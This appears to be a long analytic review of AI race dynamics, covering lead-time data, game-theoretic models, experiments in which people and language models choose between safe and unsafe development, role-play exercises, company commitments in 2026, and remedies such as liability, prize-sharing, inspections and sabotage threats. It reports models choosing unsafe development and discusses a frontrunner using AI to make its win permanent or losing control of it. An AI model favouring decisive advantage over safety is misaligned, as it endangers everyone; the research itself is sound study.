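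A company's lead lasts somewhat longer than a model's, because in some of these changes a company's new model overtook its own previous one. The website Globaia counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the lead passed from one lab to another in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best models whose weights anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by four months on average.

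These figures support the claim that catching up is easier than pulling ahead, at least for now. They are weaker evidence about the size of the prize, because leads would also be short if several companies were racing hard for a very large one. At Gan's κ of 0.075, a seven-week lead over two level rivals raises a lab's chance of winning only from 33% to 36%, and labs in that model race at full speed. The index also covers only models that Epoch can test, so it misses any lead from models that a company keeps internal.

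The greatest uncertainty is what happens once AI systems do much of the research that improves them. In Gan's main scenario, this accelerates progress. Capability rises from 0 to 1 over 18 months, but the second half of the rise takes only about three months. The next table, calculated from Gan's formulas, shows how far apart two labs would be if both followed this path and one started later.

| Lead in time | Gap in capability when the laggard starts | Gap when the frontrunner finishes |
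|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 4 months | 0.06 | 0.59 |

If progress accelerates, a four-month lead that hardly matters at the start of a takeoff covers more than half of the whole takeoff by the end. The frontrunner could also keep its best model for its own research, so that rivals can't learn from its outputs. Rivals could still steal the model, however, and progress might slow if each improvement were harder to find than the last.

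Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, in another reply to the prospect of such an acceleration, that a state has a decisive advantage only if it controls its AI, and that very rapid progress makes it more likely to lose control. This is a good reason to value coming first less, but it affects the race less than a larger prize for coming second would. In Tan's example at V = 100, leading stops being better than following once the follower gets about 44% of the value. Without a second prize, the chance of alignment would have to fall from 0.8 to 0.1 for that to happen.

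Even a wide gap in capability closes if the laggard can finish a few months later. The race is winner-takes-all only if the frontrunner can use those months to make its victory permanent, for example by disabling its rivals' projects or their nuclear deterrents. We can't tell from Epoch's data whether that is possible. It depends on how quickly a very capable AI could act on factories, armies and other governments' computers, and on whether its owner would still control it.

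## How people, language models and AI companies behave in races

Race models differ on who takes the most risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, the frontrunner cuts precautions only if the second team is close behind. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a frontrunner with a clear lead pauses while the laggard races. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the laggard also races, but only to catch up with a frontrunner that is waiting for it, and this adds no danger. In all three models, the players choose whatever is best for them. Researchers have begun to test whether people and language models choose this way.

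### The rules of the experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han asked people to act as companies in a technological race. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and 340 finished. Each competed against another randomly matched participant.

In each round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Each round also paid a small amount that depended on both players' choices.

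| A player's earnings in one round | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew which would be the last. The player who had moved further won 100 units, worth £2. If the two players were level, they split the prize.

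After the race, a winner who had made unsafe choices risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had made six unsafe choices in nine rounds faced a 40% risk. In a tie, each player faced its own risk, and a player who lost the race faced none.

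### What would pay best

Suppose first that each player chooses safe or unsafe development once, for the whole race. Two safe players tie, so each expects 50 from the prize and 9 from the nine rounds, or 59 in total. If there is no setback, an unsafe player beats a safe one and gets 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6, while the safe player gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. Two unsafe players tie and expect 50 + 18 = 68 each, again if there is no setback. The next table includes the risk of a setback.

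| Expected earnings | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, against a safe rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, against a safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe, against an unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe, against an unsafe rival | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

Let p be the maximum risk. Against a safe rival, unsafe development has the higher payoff when 121.6(1 − p) > 59, which means p < 0.515. Against an unsafe rival, it has the higher payoff when 68(1 − p) > 5.4, which means p < 0.921. If the maximum risk is below 51.5%, the only equilibrium is for both players to be unsafe. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, they are in a trust game with two equilibria: both safe or both unsafe. Above 92.1%, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe.

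The 60% and 90% versions are therefore both trust games. The 10% version isn't a dilemma, because two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones when the maximum risk is below 13.2%.

In the experiment, players could change their choice every round, which makes always choosing safe development a poor strategy. A rival can make one unsafe choice at the start, choose safe development afterwards, and win by half a step. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, one unsafe choice in a nine-round race carries only a 10% risk, so the rival's expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 for being safe throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added two strategies that copy the rival's previous choice, one starting with a safe choice and the other with an unsafe one.

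With all four strategies available, both players are unsafe in every equilibrium of the 10% and 60% versions. At 60%, a rival can still exploit a player who opens safe and then copies, by opening unsafe and then copying. The two then take turns being unsafe, and the rival is half a step ahead whenever the race stops after an odd number of rounds. The rival's expected payoff is about 61, slightly more than the 59 from mutual safety. At 90% it falls to about 46, and the only equilibrium is for both players to open safe and then copy. Players who follow the theory should therefore be almost always unsafe in the first two versions and almost always safe in the third.

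### What people did

People responded far less to the risk. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They added the 10% version later, after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted.

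The higher rate at 10% is only just statistically significant, and the difference disappears when the analysis controls for participants' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The three versions also ran at different times and with different groups of people. South Africans made up 69% of participants in the 10% version, 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version.

Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. The riskiness of the gamble they chose did not predict how often they chose unsafe development.

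The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous choice. If that choice was unsafe, a player's odds of choosing unsafely more than doubled, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. But in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows each pair to have its own general level of unsafe play, the estimated effect is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance. People may have been copying their rival's last move, or each pair may have settled into its own pattern early on.

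The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each extra step of lead cut a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, for example from a 50% chance to 43%. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis also includes the player's first choice in the race. When a player's own last choice was unsafe, the estimate is that being ahead made them slightly more likely to take risks. A simpler analysis, with a single effect of position across all situations, shows no significant effect. The researchers had not planned any of these tests before they saw the data.

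The rules also give a laggard a reason to be reckless that a real one might not have. An unsafe choice has a higher payoff in every round, and only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose sees no downside to taking risks. A real laggard might cause an accident during its own tests, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' extended model, or be harmed by an accident the winner causes.

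The experiment therefore offers more support for the idea that people take risks in response to their rivals' risk-taking than for the idea that people take more risks when they are behind. If people do respond to rivals this way, one careless competitor could lower standards on both sides, whether it is ahead or behind.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to people's 56%. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

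The models also differed in how they responded to the risk. The next table gives the percentage of unsafe choices for people and for the five models that Pham and colleagues tested first. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0 | 80.1 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8 | 70.8 | 62.6 |
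| People | 64.0 | 55.8 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7 | 49.6 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, acting unsafely in almost every decision when the maximum was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%. The theory predicts this pattern for those two versions. The same pattern also earns the most for two players who always act alike, as two copies of one model tend to.

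GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but its choices depended little on its rival's. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice from five facts about the race. The rival's previous choice carried 48% of the weight in predicting people's choices but only 7% in predicting GPT-5.4-nano's. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people in this respect, at 51%. The gap between the players mattered most for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk mattered most for two of the Gemini models.

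People also played in more varied ways than the models. The researchers grouped the opening rounds of all 760 players by similarity and found eleven patterns of play, all of which occurred among people. But 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three of them, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. A simulation that replaced people with copies of one model would therefore miss much of the range of human behaviour.

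A short instruction could affect the models' choices more than anything else in the game. Pham and colleagues gave some models one of six descriptions of the company executive's attitude to risk. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. So if companies used such models to make decisions in a race, the models' caution would depend heavily on how the companies described the job.

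It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17%. A model like this can produce a plausible series of moves without weighing the risk.

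### More than two competitors

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams usually mean less safety. Pham and colleagues ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models, and neither model became steadily less safe as the number of players rose. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16.2% of the time with three players, 26.8% with four and 21.9% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 83.7%, 87.0% and 84.0% of the time.

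Adding players to these races also changes the rewards, so the races don't isolate the effect of extra competitors. If everyone chooses safe development, each player earns 1 unit per round in a two-player race, nothing in a four-player race and −0.2 in a five-player race. If everyone chooses unsafe development, each still earns 0.8 with five players. Safe development therefore becomes unprofitable as players are added, regardless of what they think of their rivals.

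When given no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano behaved as if falling behind made it bolder. It made unsafe choices in 20% of decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead, and in 33% when it was last. When the description called for a bold executive, the order reversed, with 63% for leaders and 50% for players in last place. The reversal may come from the rules of the game, because a player that makes many unsafe choices moves faster and so tends to be in front. The same problem makes it hard to learn from real races whether a company became careless because it was leading or was already careless and got ahead that way.

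### When everyone shares the danger

In both studies, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk and won, so neither tests a shared catastrophe. Tan's cancellation can't arise in such a game, because a player can avoid the danger by letting its rival win.

Other experiments include the danger but not the race. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a game that economists and biologists devised to study climate change. Six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, all six lose it with probability p.

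If the group reaches the target through equal payments, each player keeps 20. If nobody pays and the risk of losing everything is p, each player expects to keep 40(1 − p), which is less than 20 when p is above one half. At a 90% risk, a player whose share is needed to reach the target keeps 20 by paying it and expects only 4 by paying nothing. But if the other players pay nothing, a player can't reach the target alone and does best to pay nothing too. This is a trust game, like the race with a high shared danger in Abraham and colleagues' model.

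In the original experiment with people, which Huynh and colleagues cite, half of the groups reached the target when missing it carried a 90% risk of ruin, and none did when the risk was 10%. A greater shared danger therefore led people to hold back more, as Abraham and colleagues and Fudenberg and Koh would predict, but half of the groups still failed at the higher risk. The result is only somewhat encouraging for restraint in a race, because nobody in this game can win a prize by letting the others down.

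The five language models that Huynh and colleagues tested were generous but insensitive to the level of risk. Four paid about 20 units per player at every risk above zero, and four paid even at zero risk, when the money protected nothing. When the researchers told the models that only their own earnings mattered, most stopped paying at zero risk, but only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at a low risk and its full share at a high one. Several models correctly identified which choice would earn more at each level of risk but played the same way regardless.

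Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite took part in both studies. Most of its decisions in the race were unsafe, but it almost always contributed exactly its fair share to the pool. A model's cooperation in one game is therefore poor evidence of how it would act in another, especially since the pool instructions said that the group "must" reach its target.

In the game with a shared pool, one uncooperative player could also make the whole group fail. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually paid nothing in the last round and the others had not paid enough extra to make up for it. Groups that had paid more than they needed to could still reach the target. An agreement between AI developers that keeps risk just below a safe limit would be similarly vulnerable to a single developer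 that didn't cooperate.

Han worked on all three of these studies, and several of the other researchers worked on both language model studies, so the results do not yet independently confirm each other.

### Acting out the race

Role-playing exercises can combine a race with a catastrophe that threatens everyone. In *Intelligence Rising*, small teams play the governments of the United States and China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI that would transform society as much as farming did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the three people who ran the exercise saw in 43 games between 2020 and 2024. In at least 10 games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance.

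Races usually broke out between the companies, which stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Companies tended to side with their own governments. Players seldom managed to cooperate unless a government forced them to, and deception was common even after they agreed to slow down. But the games that ended well almost always involved coordination between rivals.

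In these games, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system, an option that the experiments didn't offer. Katzke and Futerman expect states to do the same, while Tan's payoffs don't include this possibility. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, so the race did not always produce a single winner.

These observations are suggestive at best. Gruetzemacher and colleagues relied on the recollections of three people who had helped design the game, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They designed the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which means the frequent races partly reflect their own expectations. The games are more informative about what players did once a race had started, such as hiding information and turning to force.

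### What AI companies did in 2026

Recent leads in AI have been too short for any company to act as a settled frontrunner or laggard, so the race models' predictions for evenly matched rivals are probably the most relevant.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when safety measures fell behind, which fits those predictions. Jared Kaplan defended the change by arguing that holding back alone would help nobody. A firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model reasons the same way when it is sure that an equally advanced rival will race, and Tan's player reasons similarly just before its rival deploys.

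Gan's model supports only part of Kaplan's argument. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, one lab's restraint achieves "much less than a common rule" but still lowers the risk for everyone. It also lowers that lab's own chance of winning, and a company might well drop its promise for that reason.

Factors that have little to do with a race could also explain the change. A long pause would cost a company revenue even if no rival were close to building AGI. A public promise creates legal and reputational risks if the company later breaks it, and it is hard to define the point at which safety measures have fallen behind. Anthropic's reasons would be easier to identify if its competitors adopted a similar commitment, because Anthropic should then be willing to restore its own if the race was the main obstacle.

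The race between AI companies looks like a trust game, since company leaders, including Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, have said they would prefer to slow down together. The heads of several rival firms backed Amodei's essay in September.

But players in a prisoner's dilemma would also sincerely welcome a joint slowdown, because it is better for both than mutual racing. Each would then break the agreement if it could. A company can support a joint slowdown without giving anything up until the slowdown begins. The September statements therefore show that the leaders see mutual racing as worse than mutual restraint, but not that any of them would keep to an agreement.

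The leaders may have had other motives. A firm could use a general slowdown to catch up if it is behind or to protect its lead if it is ahead. Companies that expect regulation may want to influence the rules, and calling for caution can improve a company's public reputation. The companies in *Intelligence Rising* also spoke up for safety in front of governments while they raced.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July had less to gain from such tactics. Fudenberg and Koh list it as a statement from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. A catastrophe that killed people everywhere would harm an employee as much as a chief executive, but the employee would usually receive a much smaller share of the prize. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, an employee has more to lose from a catastrophe relative to what they could win, which favours restraint. The people who choose a company's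 speed may weigh the risk against the prize differently, and the employees who signed are probably more worried than those who didn't.

We can't tell from the White House Accord which game the companies are in, because it sets no limit on their speed. Companies that wanted to slow down but didn't trust each other could accept those terms, and so could companies that intended to keep racing.

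## What would change the incentive to deploy early

The White House Accord does not change the payoffs of racing, and Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they don't either. He proposes making the first deployer pay for a failure and giving its rival a share of a success. Other researchers propose changing what each player knows about its rival, the price of computing power, or the consequences of trying to win.

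In Tan's running example, an AGI worth V = 100 has a probability π = 0.8 of being aligned, each player loses D = 500 in a catastrophe, and the leader invests I = 10 and takes the whole prize. The expected payoff is −30 for leading and −100 for following. Players prefer leading to following when V is above the preemption threshold of 12.5.

### Making the first deployer pay

The danger cancels in Tan's model because the leader and the follower bear the same loss. A liability that falls only on the leader doesn't cancel. If the leader owes D_private whenever its AGI is misaligned, the payoffs in a winner-takes-all race (S = 0) are:

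Leader: πV − (1 − π)(D + D_private) − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

Setting them equal removes D but not the liability, so the preemption threshold becomes

V = (I + (1 − π)D_private)/π.

In the example, each 100 of liability raises the threshold by 25. The social threshold, (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, is the value at which deployment stops being a loss for the two players together. To raise the threshold that far, the liability must be 2D, which Tan calls the double liability rule. Here 2D is 1,000, which raises the threshold from 12.5 to 262.5.

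The liability moves the suicide region upwards but does not eliminate it, although Tan says it does. It also lowers the leader's own payoff, so the break-even threshold rises from 137.5 to (10 + 0.2 × 1,500)/0.8 = 387.5. The region used to run from 12.5 to 137.5 and now runs from 262.5 to 387.5, so its width is unchanged. At V = 262.5 the leader expects 210 − 300 − 10 = −100, the same as the follower. Players would still rush into a deployment that each expects to lose from, although whoever collects the liability now gains as much as the two players lose together.

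Liability works better if the leader pays it to the follower. Each unit then widens the gap between their payoffs by two, because the leader loses one and the follower gains one, so a liability of D is enough. With a liability of 500, the preemption and break-even thresholds are both 262.5, and the suicide region disappears.

Liability due after a catastrophe is worthless if nobody survives to collect it. Tan therefore wants the deployer to post the money in advance, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. The deployer would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. Tan's formula doesn't match this design, because in the formula the leader pays only when the AGI is misaligned. If the leader is certain to forfeit the money by deploying without a certificate, the threshold is (I + D_private)/π, and collateral of 200 has the same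 effect as a liability of 1,000.

Tan accepts that no company or state could post 2D if D is the cost of an existential catastrophe, and they couldn't pay a forfeit of 2(1 − π)D either unless the risk were tiny. He thinks liability is most useful for severe but survivable disasters, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. He argues that it would also deter existential failures, because both kinds come from misalignment and a developer can't know beforehand which it is risking. Such deterrence is plausible for faults that a safety certifier can find, but not for a system that passes every test and fails later.

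A smaller liability can still help. At V = 100, any liability above 350 makes following the better choice. This threshold rises with the prize, reaching 3,950 at V = 1,000. It also rises with the harm the follower expects from losing. If living under a winner with an aligned AGI would leave the follower 50 worse off, the threshold at V = 100 is 550. Tan concedes that a leader may regard the forfeit as "a rational price to pay for total strategic dominance".

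Liability also needs an authority that can collect from both players. A government can do this for companies on its own territory, but Tan's players are sovereign, so they would have to create the authority themselves and hand over the money before either had won.

### Sharing the prize

Prize-sharing raises the payoff from following instead of lowering the payoff from leading. If the follower gets a share S of the AGI's value, the preemption threshold is I/((1 − 2S)π). Tan looks for the share that lifts it to the social threshold:

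I/((1 − 2S)π) = (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π

Cancelling π and rearranging gives 1 − 2S = I/(I + 2(1 − π)D), and therefore

S* = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D).

In the example, S* is 100/210, or 0.476. At this share, the break-even threshold is also 262.5, so neither player has a reason to deploy at a loss.

| Follower's share | Preemption threshold | Break-even threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 137.5 |
| 0.2 | 20.8 | 171.9 |
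| 0.4 | 62.5 | 229.2 |
| 0.476 | 262.5 | 262.5 |

Most of the effect of sharing the prize comes from the last few percentage points before an equal split. Giving the follower a fifth of the prize hardly changes the race, whereas each unit of liability has the same effect, starting with the first. Tan recommends adjusting the share to the severity of the danger, but the adjustment is small. If D were 5,000, S* would be 0.498. For any very large catastrophe, the players need to split the prize almost equally.

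Tan suggests doing this through a windfall clause. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed the idea in *The Windfall Clause*, as a promise by AI firms to give away part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) followed with a full report under the same title. The payments work like an income tax, with brackets based on the firm's profits as a share of the world's total output.

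| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this bracket given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

In one illustration, a firm makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes $488 billion, just under 10% of that profit. Even a firm whose profit equalled world output would owe only about 47% of it.

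The money would also go to humanity broadly rather than to the losing firm. In Tan's model, if the leader gives 47.6% of the prize to outsiders, the preemption threshold rises only to 10/(0.524 × 0.8) = 23.9, compared with 262.5 if the same share goes to the follower. The threshold rises less because the leader's prize shrinks but the follower still gets nothing.

The donation has a larger effect in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where teams choose how careful to be. Suppose that for each of two teams, winning is worth 100, losing safely is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −100. If the winner gives half its prize to outsiders, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.33, and the probability of disaster falls from 0.42 to 0.30 when capabilities are public and μ = 1. A windfall clause may therefore make developers more careful even if it doesn't persuade them to wait.

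Signing early is cheap because success is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a firm with a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion and then paying $488 billion every year. At a discount rate of 10%, the promise costs the firm about $650 million today, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Bova and colleagues find that firms would not want to withdraw after learning how capable their competitors are, so an early promise is credible up to that point.

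A player is more likely to break a promise to share the gains after winning than after learning that it is likely to win. A firm or state with decisive power could ignore the courts meant to enforce its promise, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause probably can't stop a firm from deliberately breaking it. If both players see even a 10% chance that the winner will keep everything, a promised share of 0.476 is worth only 0.429 on average, and the preemption threshold drops from 262.5 to 87.5. At a 50% chance, it drops to 23.9.

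Tan's argument for winner-takes-all undermines his remedy, because the more completely AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, the less a rival can rely on a promise to share it. Sharing something before the race ends is safer for the rival. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a model by Stafford and Trager in which a frontrunner shares some of its technology with a laggard that agrees to leave the race. The frontrunner has reason to offer this if the two are not too close in capability.

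A forum post, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, objects that the clause would mainly benefit the winning firm's managers. If they choose who receives the money, they keep the influence that comes with it, so the people who decide how fast the firm moves still have nearly as much to gain from winning as they would without the clause. An independent distributor would avoid this, but firms might be less willing to sign.

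### Proof of how close the rival is

Verification changes what a player believes about its rival. A player that knows its rival can't deploy for two years can use the time for safety research. At Tan's learning rate, two more years of research would raise π from 0.8 to 0.87, and the expected payoff from leading at V = 100 would change from a loss of 30 to a gain of about 10.

Near the end of the race, the same inspections can raise the chance of catastrophe. In Tan's example, deploying first becomes the better choice when the chance that the rival deploys reaches 30%. Suppose the rival has a 20% chance of being ready to deploy and, if ready, a 50% chance of going ahead. Without inspections, the overall chance that it deploys is 10%, so the player waits, and the chance of catastrophe is 2%. If inspectors report whether the rival is ready, the player still waits when it isn't, but deploys when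 it is, because the chance that the rival deploys is then 50%. This doubles the chance of catastrophe to 4%.

The inspections do harm here because they reveal the rival's capabilities but not its intentions. Tan recommends combining verification with prize-sharing, so that a player who learns its rival is ready to deploy has less to fear from letting it deploy first.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two states could sustain a pause with inspections. The laggard starts six months behind and gets about four fifths of its progress from what the frontrunner has already discovered. It has less left to learn from the frontrunner as the gap closes, so if the frontrunner halts, the laggard needs 12 months to catch up. The frontrunner therefore has up to 12 months to notice a secret advance by the laggard and respond.

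Each state gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A state that advances in secret gets 3.2 if its rival finds out too late. If inspectors catch it in time, the rival restarts and both get 1.0. If the chance of being caught in time is c, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2c on average, which is less than 2.5 when c is above 32%. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they would probably not catch it in time. But with c just above 32%, a state that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so the pause depends on both states making this calculation.

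The states must also be willing to pay for the inspections. A shorter response time requires more intensive monitoring to reach the same 32%, and in Gan's example the cost exceeds the gain from pausing once the response time falls below 6.9 months. The response time shrinks during the pause because the states keep adding computing power while their research is halted, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. It falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, and the pause becomes too expensive to protect after 18.9 months.

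How long the pause can last in Gan's model depends on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. Halving the cost of inspections raises the limit to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost prevents the pause from starting. If the frontrunner needs two months to restart its programme, the limit falls to 10.9 months. If both states also commit to the same safety research and let inspectors check it, the limit rises to 25.5 months. The model can be used to test proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause for five years from 2035.

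When rivals are closely matched, a cheater can take the lead sooner. A laggard that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the frontrunner catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is too much at the original cost but affordable at half that cost. If the two states are level, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, so a pause can work only if a small lead is not enough to win. The pause can last about a year if a cheater needs 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, but it can't start if the cheater needs only six. Recent leads in AI have lasted weeks or months, so these cases are closer to present conditions than Gan's main example.

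A more dangerous race can make a pause harder to sustain, because it weakens each state's threat to restart development if the other cheats. The threat works only if a state that discovers cheating would rather restart than stay paused. In Gan's main scenario, a race between the two states has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the frontrunner would rather stay paused and let the cheater continue. Restarting becomes credible only after about six months of joint safety research, and after about ten months the time left to respond is too short. This problem does not arise in Tan's model, where responding to a rival adds no danger.

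Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused frontrunner is valuable in itself. In the main example, a laggard that cheats from the first day passes the frontrunner, but after the pause ends, the frontrunner still completes the takeoff first. If all that matters is who completes the takeoff first, this laggard gains nothing decisive by cheating, and the pause is easier to protect than Gan's dates suggest. The dates are relevant if a temporary lead is enough to disable the other side's programme.

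Inspections do not remove the bad equilibrium either. Even after signing the agreement and paying for the inspectors, two states may both race if each expects the other to.

### Cheaper computing power

Governments and cloud companies can influence a race through the price of computing power without asking developers to agree to anything. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total performance. Its performance p and its safety s are

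p = B × (computing power for performance)^β

s = A × (computing power for safety)^α × p^(−θ).

Here s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The last exponent, θ, measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. A negative θ means it is easier.

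If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise from 4 to 4.8. With θ = 1.5, they fall to 3.4, because the extra performance adds more danger than the extra safety work removes. Jensen and colleagues find that for identical developers, more expensive computing power makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Below that value, cheaper computing power makes disaster less likely.

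Nobody knows the value of θ for AGI. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence from 2022 that language models trained to be helpful and those trained to be harmless improve similarly with size. This suggests that α and β may be similar, but it is weak evidence of how much harder a far more capable system would be to control.

A large enough subsidy for one developer, by contrast, makes it hard for the others to compete, and the favoured developer can spend its subsidised computing power on safety. Jensen and colleagues find that the government can then make the probability of disaster as small as it likes, provided that a disaster would leave the developer worse off. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a long lead lets a developer be more cautious. But Jensen and colleagues assume that developers want performance only to win. A developer that also earned more from a better system would keep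 pushing for performance after its rivals had dropped out.

Moderate subsidies can backfire. When capable systems are much harder to make safe (high θ), subsidizing the more productive developer is better than subsidizing its rival, because it eases the pressure on the developer most likely to win. When θ is very high, giving no subsidy is better than subsidizing either one.

Favouring the more cautious developer isn't always wise either. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer believes safety is trivially easy, subsidising its rival is better. If the developers differ only a little in how easy they think safety is, subsidising the more cautious one may do harm. If they differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less worried one is often safer, because the worried developer won't cut its precautions much to keep up, while the less worried one has less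 need to rush once it is ahead.

Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, so the results are regularities rather than proofs. The model also doesn't represent timing. In Tan's terms, a subsidy that improves safety raises π, which makes deployment less dangerous but also lowers the preemption threshold. Cheaper safety research can therefore improve the outcome of an early deployment without delaying it.

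### Threats of sabotage

The threat that rivals will sabotage a bid for dominance, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, lowers the leader's expected payoff. Unlike liability, which also lowers that payoff, the threat doesn't require an authority to collect damages.

Sabotage also gives a player an alternative to leading and following, and the size of the catastrophe, D, doesn't cancel out when the player compares sabotage with leading. In Tan's example, a player whose rival is about to deploy gets −30 by leading and −100 by following. If it could reliably stop the rival by giving up 20, and nobody then deployed, it would get −20. If D were 5,000, leading would give it −930, so it would be willing to give up far more to stop the rival.

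Part of that cost is the risk of war. If a war would lower the player's payoff by 2,000, the player should choose sabotage over leading when the chance of war is below 0.5% at D = 500, or below about 45% at D = 5,000. A greater shared danger can therefore make the threat of sabotage more credible, which restrains the race, but it can also make war more likely if the threat fails.

States with little chance of building AGI first can make the same threat. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* gives the example of Russia, which would not stand by while the United States gained a monopoly on power. Having more states with a reason to intervene makes a bid for dominance riskier, but it also makes miscalculation more likely.

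*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a best case in which countries might restrain their own projects to avoid provoking others, and nobody carries out the threat of sabotage. Otherwise, countries could escalate from cyberattacks to destroying data centres or chip supply chains.

*Against racing to AGI* points out that deterrence works only if the main decision-makers already believe that pressing ahead would bring sabotage or military escalation. A government that doesn't understand the threat, or doubts it, will press ahead and provoke that response. But a race without deterrence also risks escalation, so the fair comparison is between the dangers of deterrence and the dangers of racing without it.

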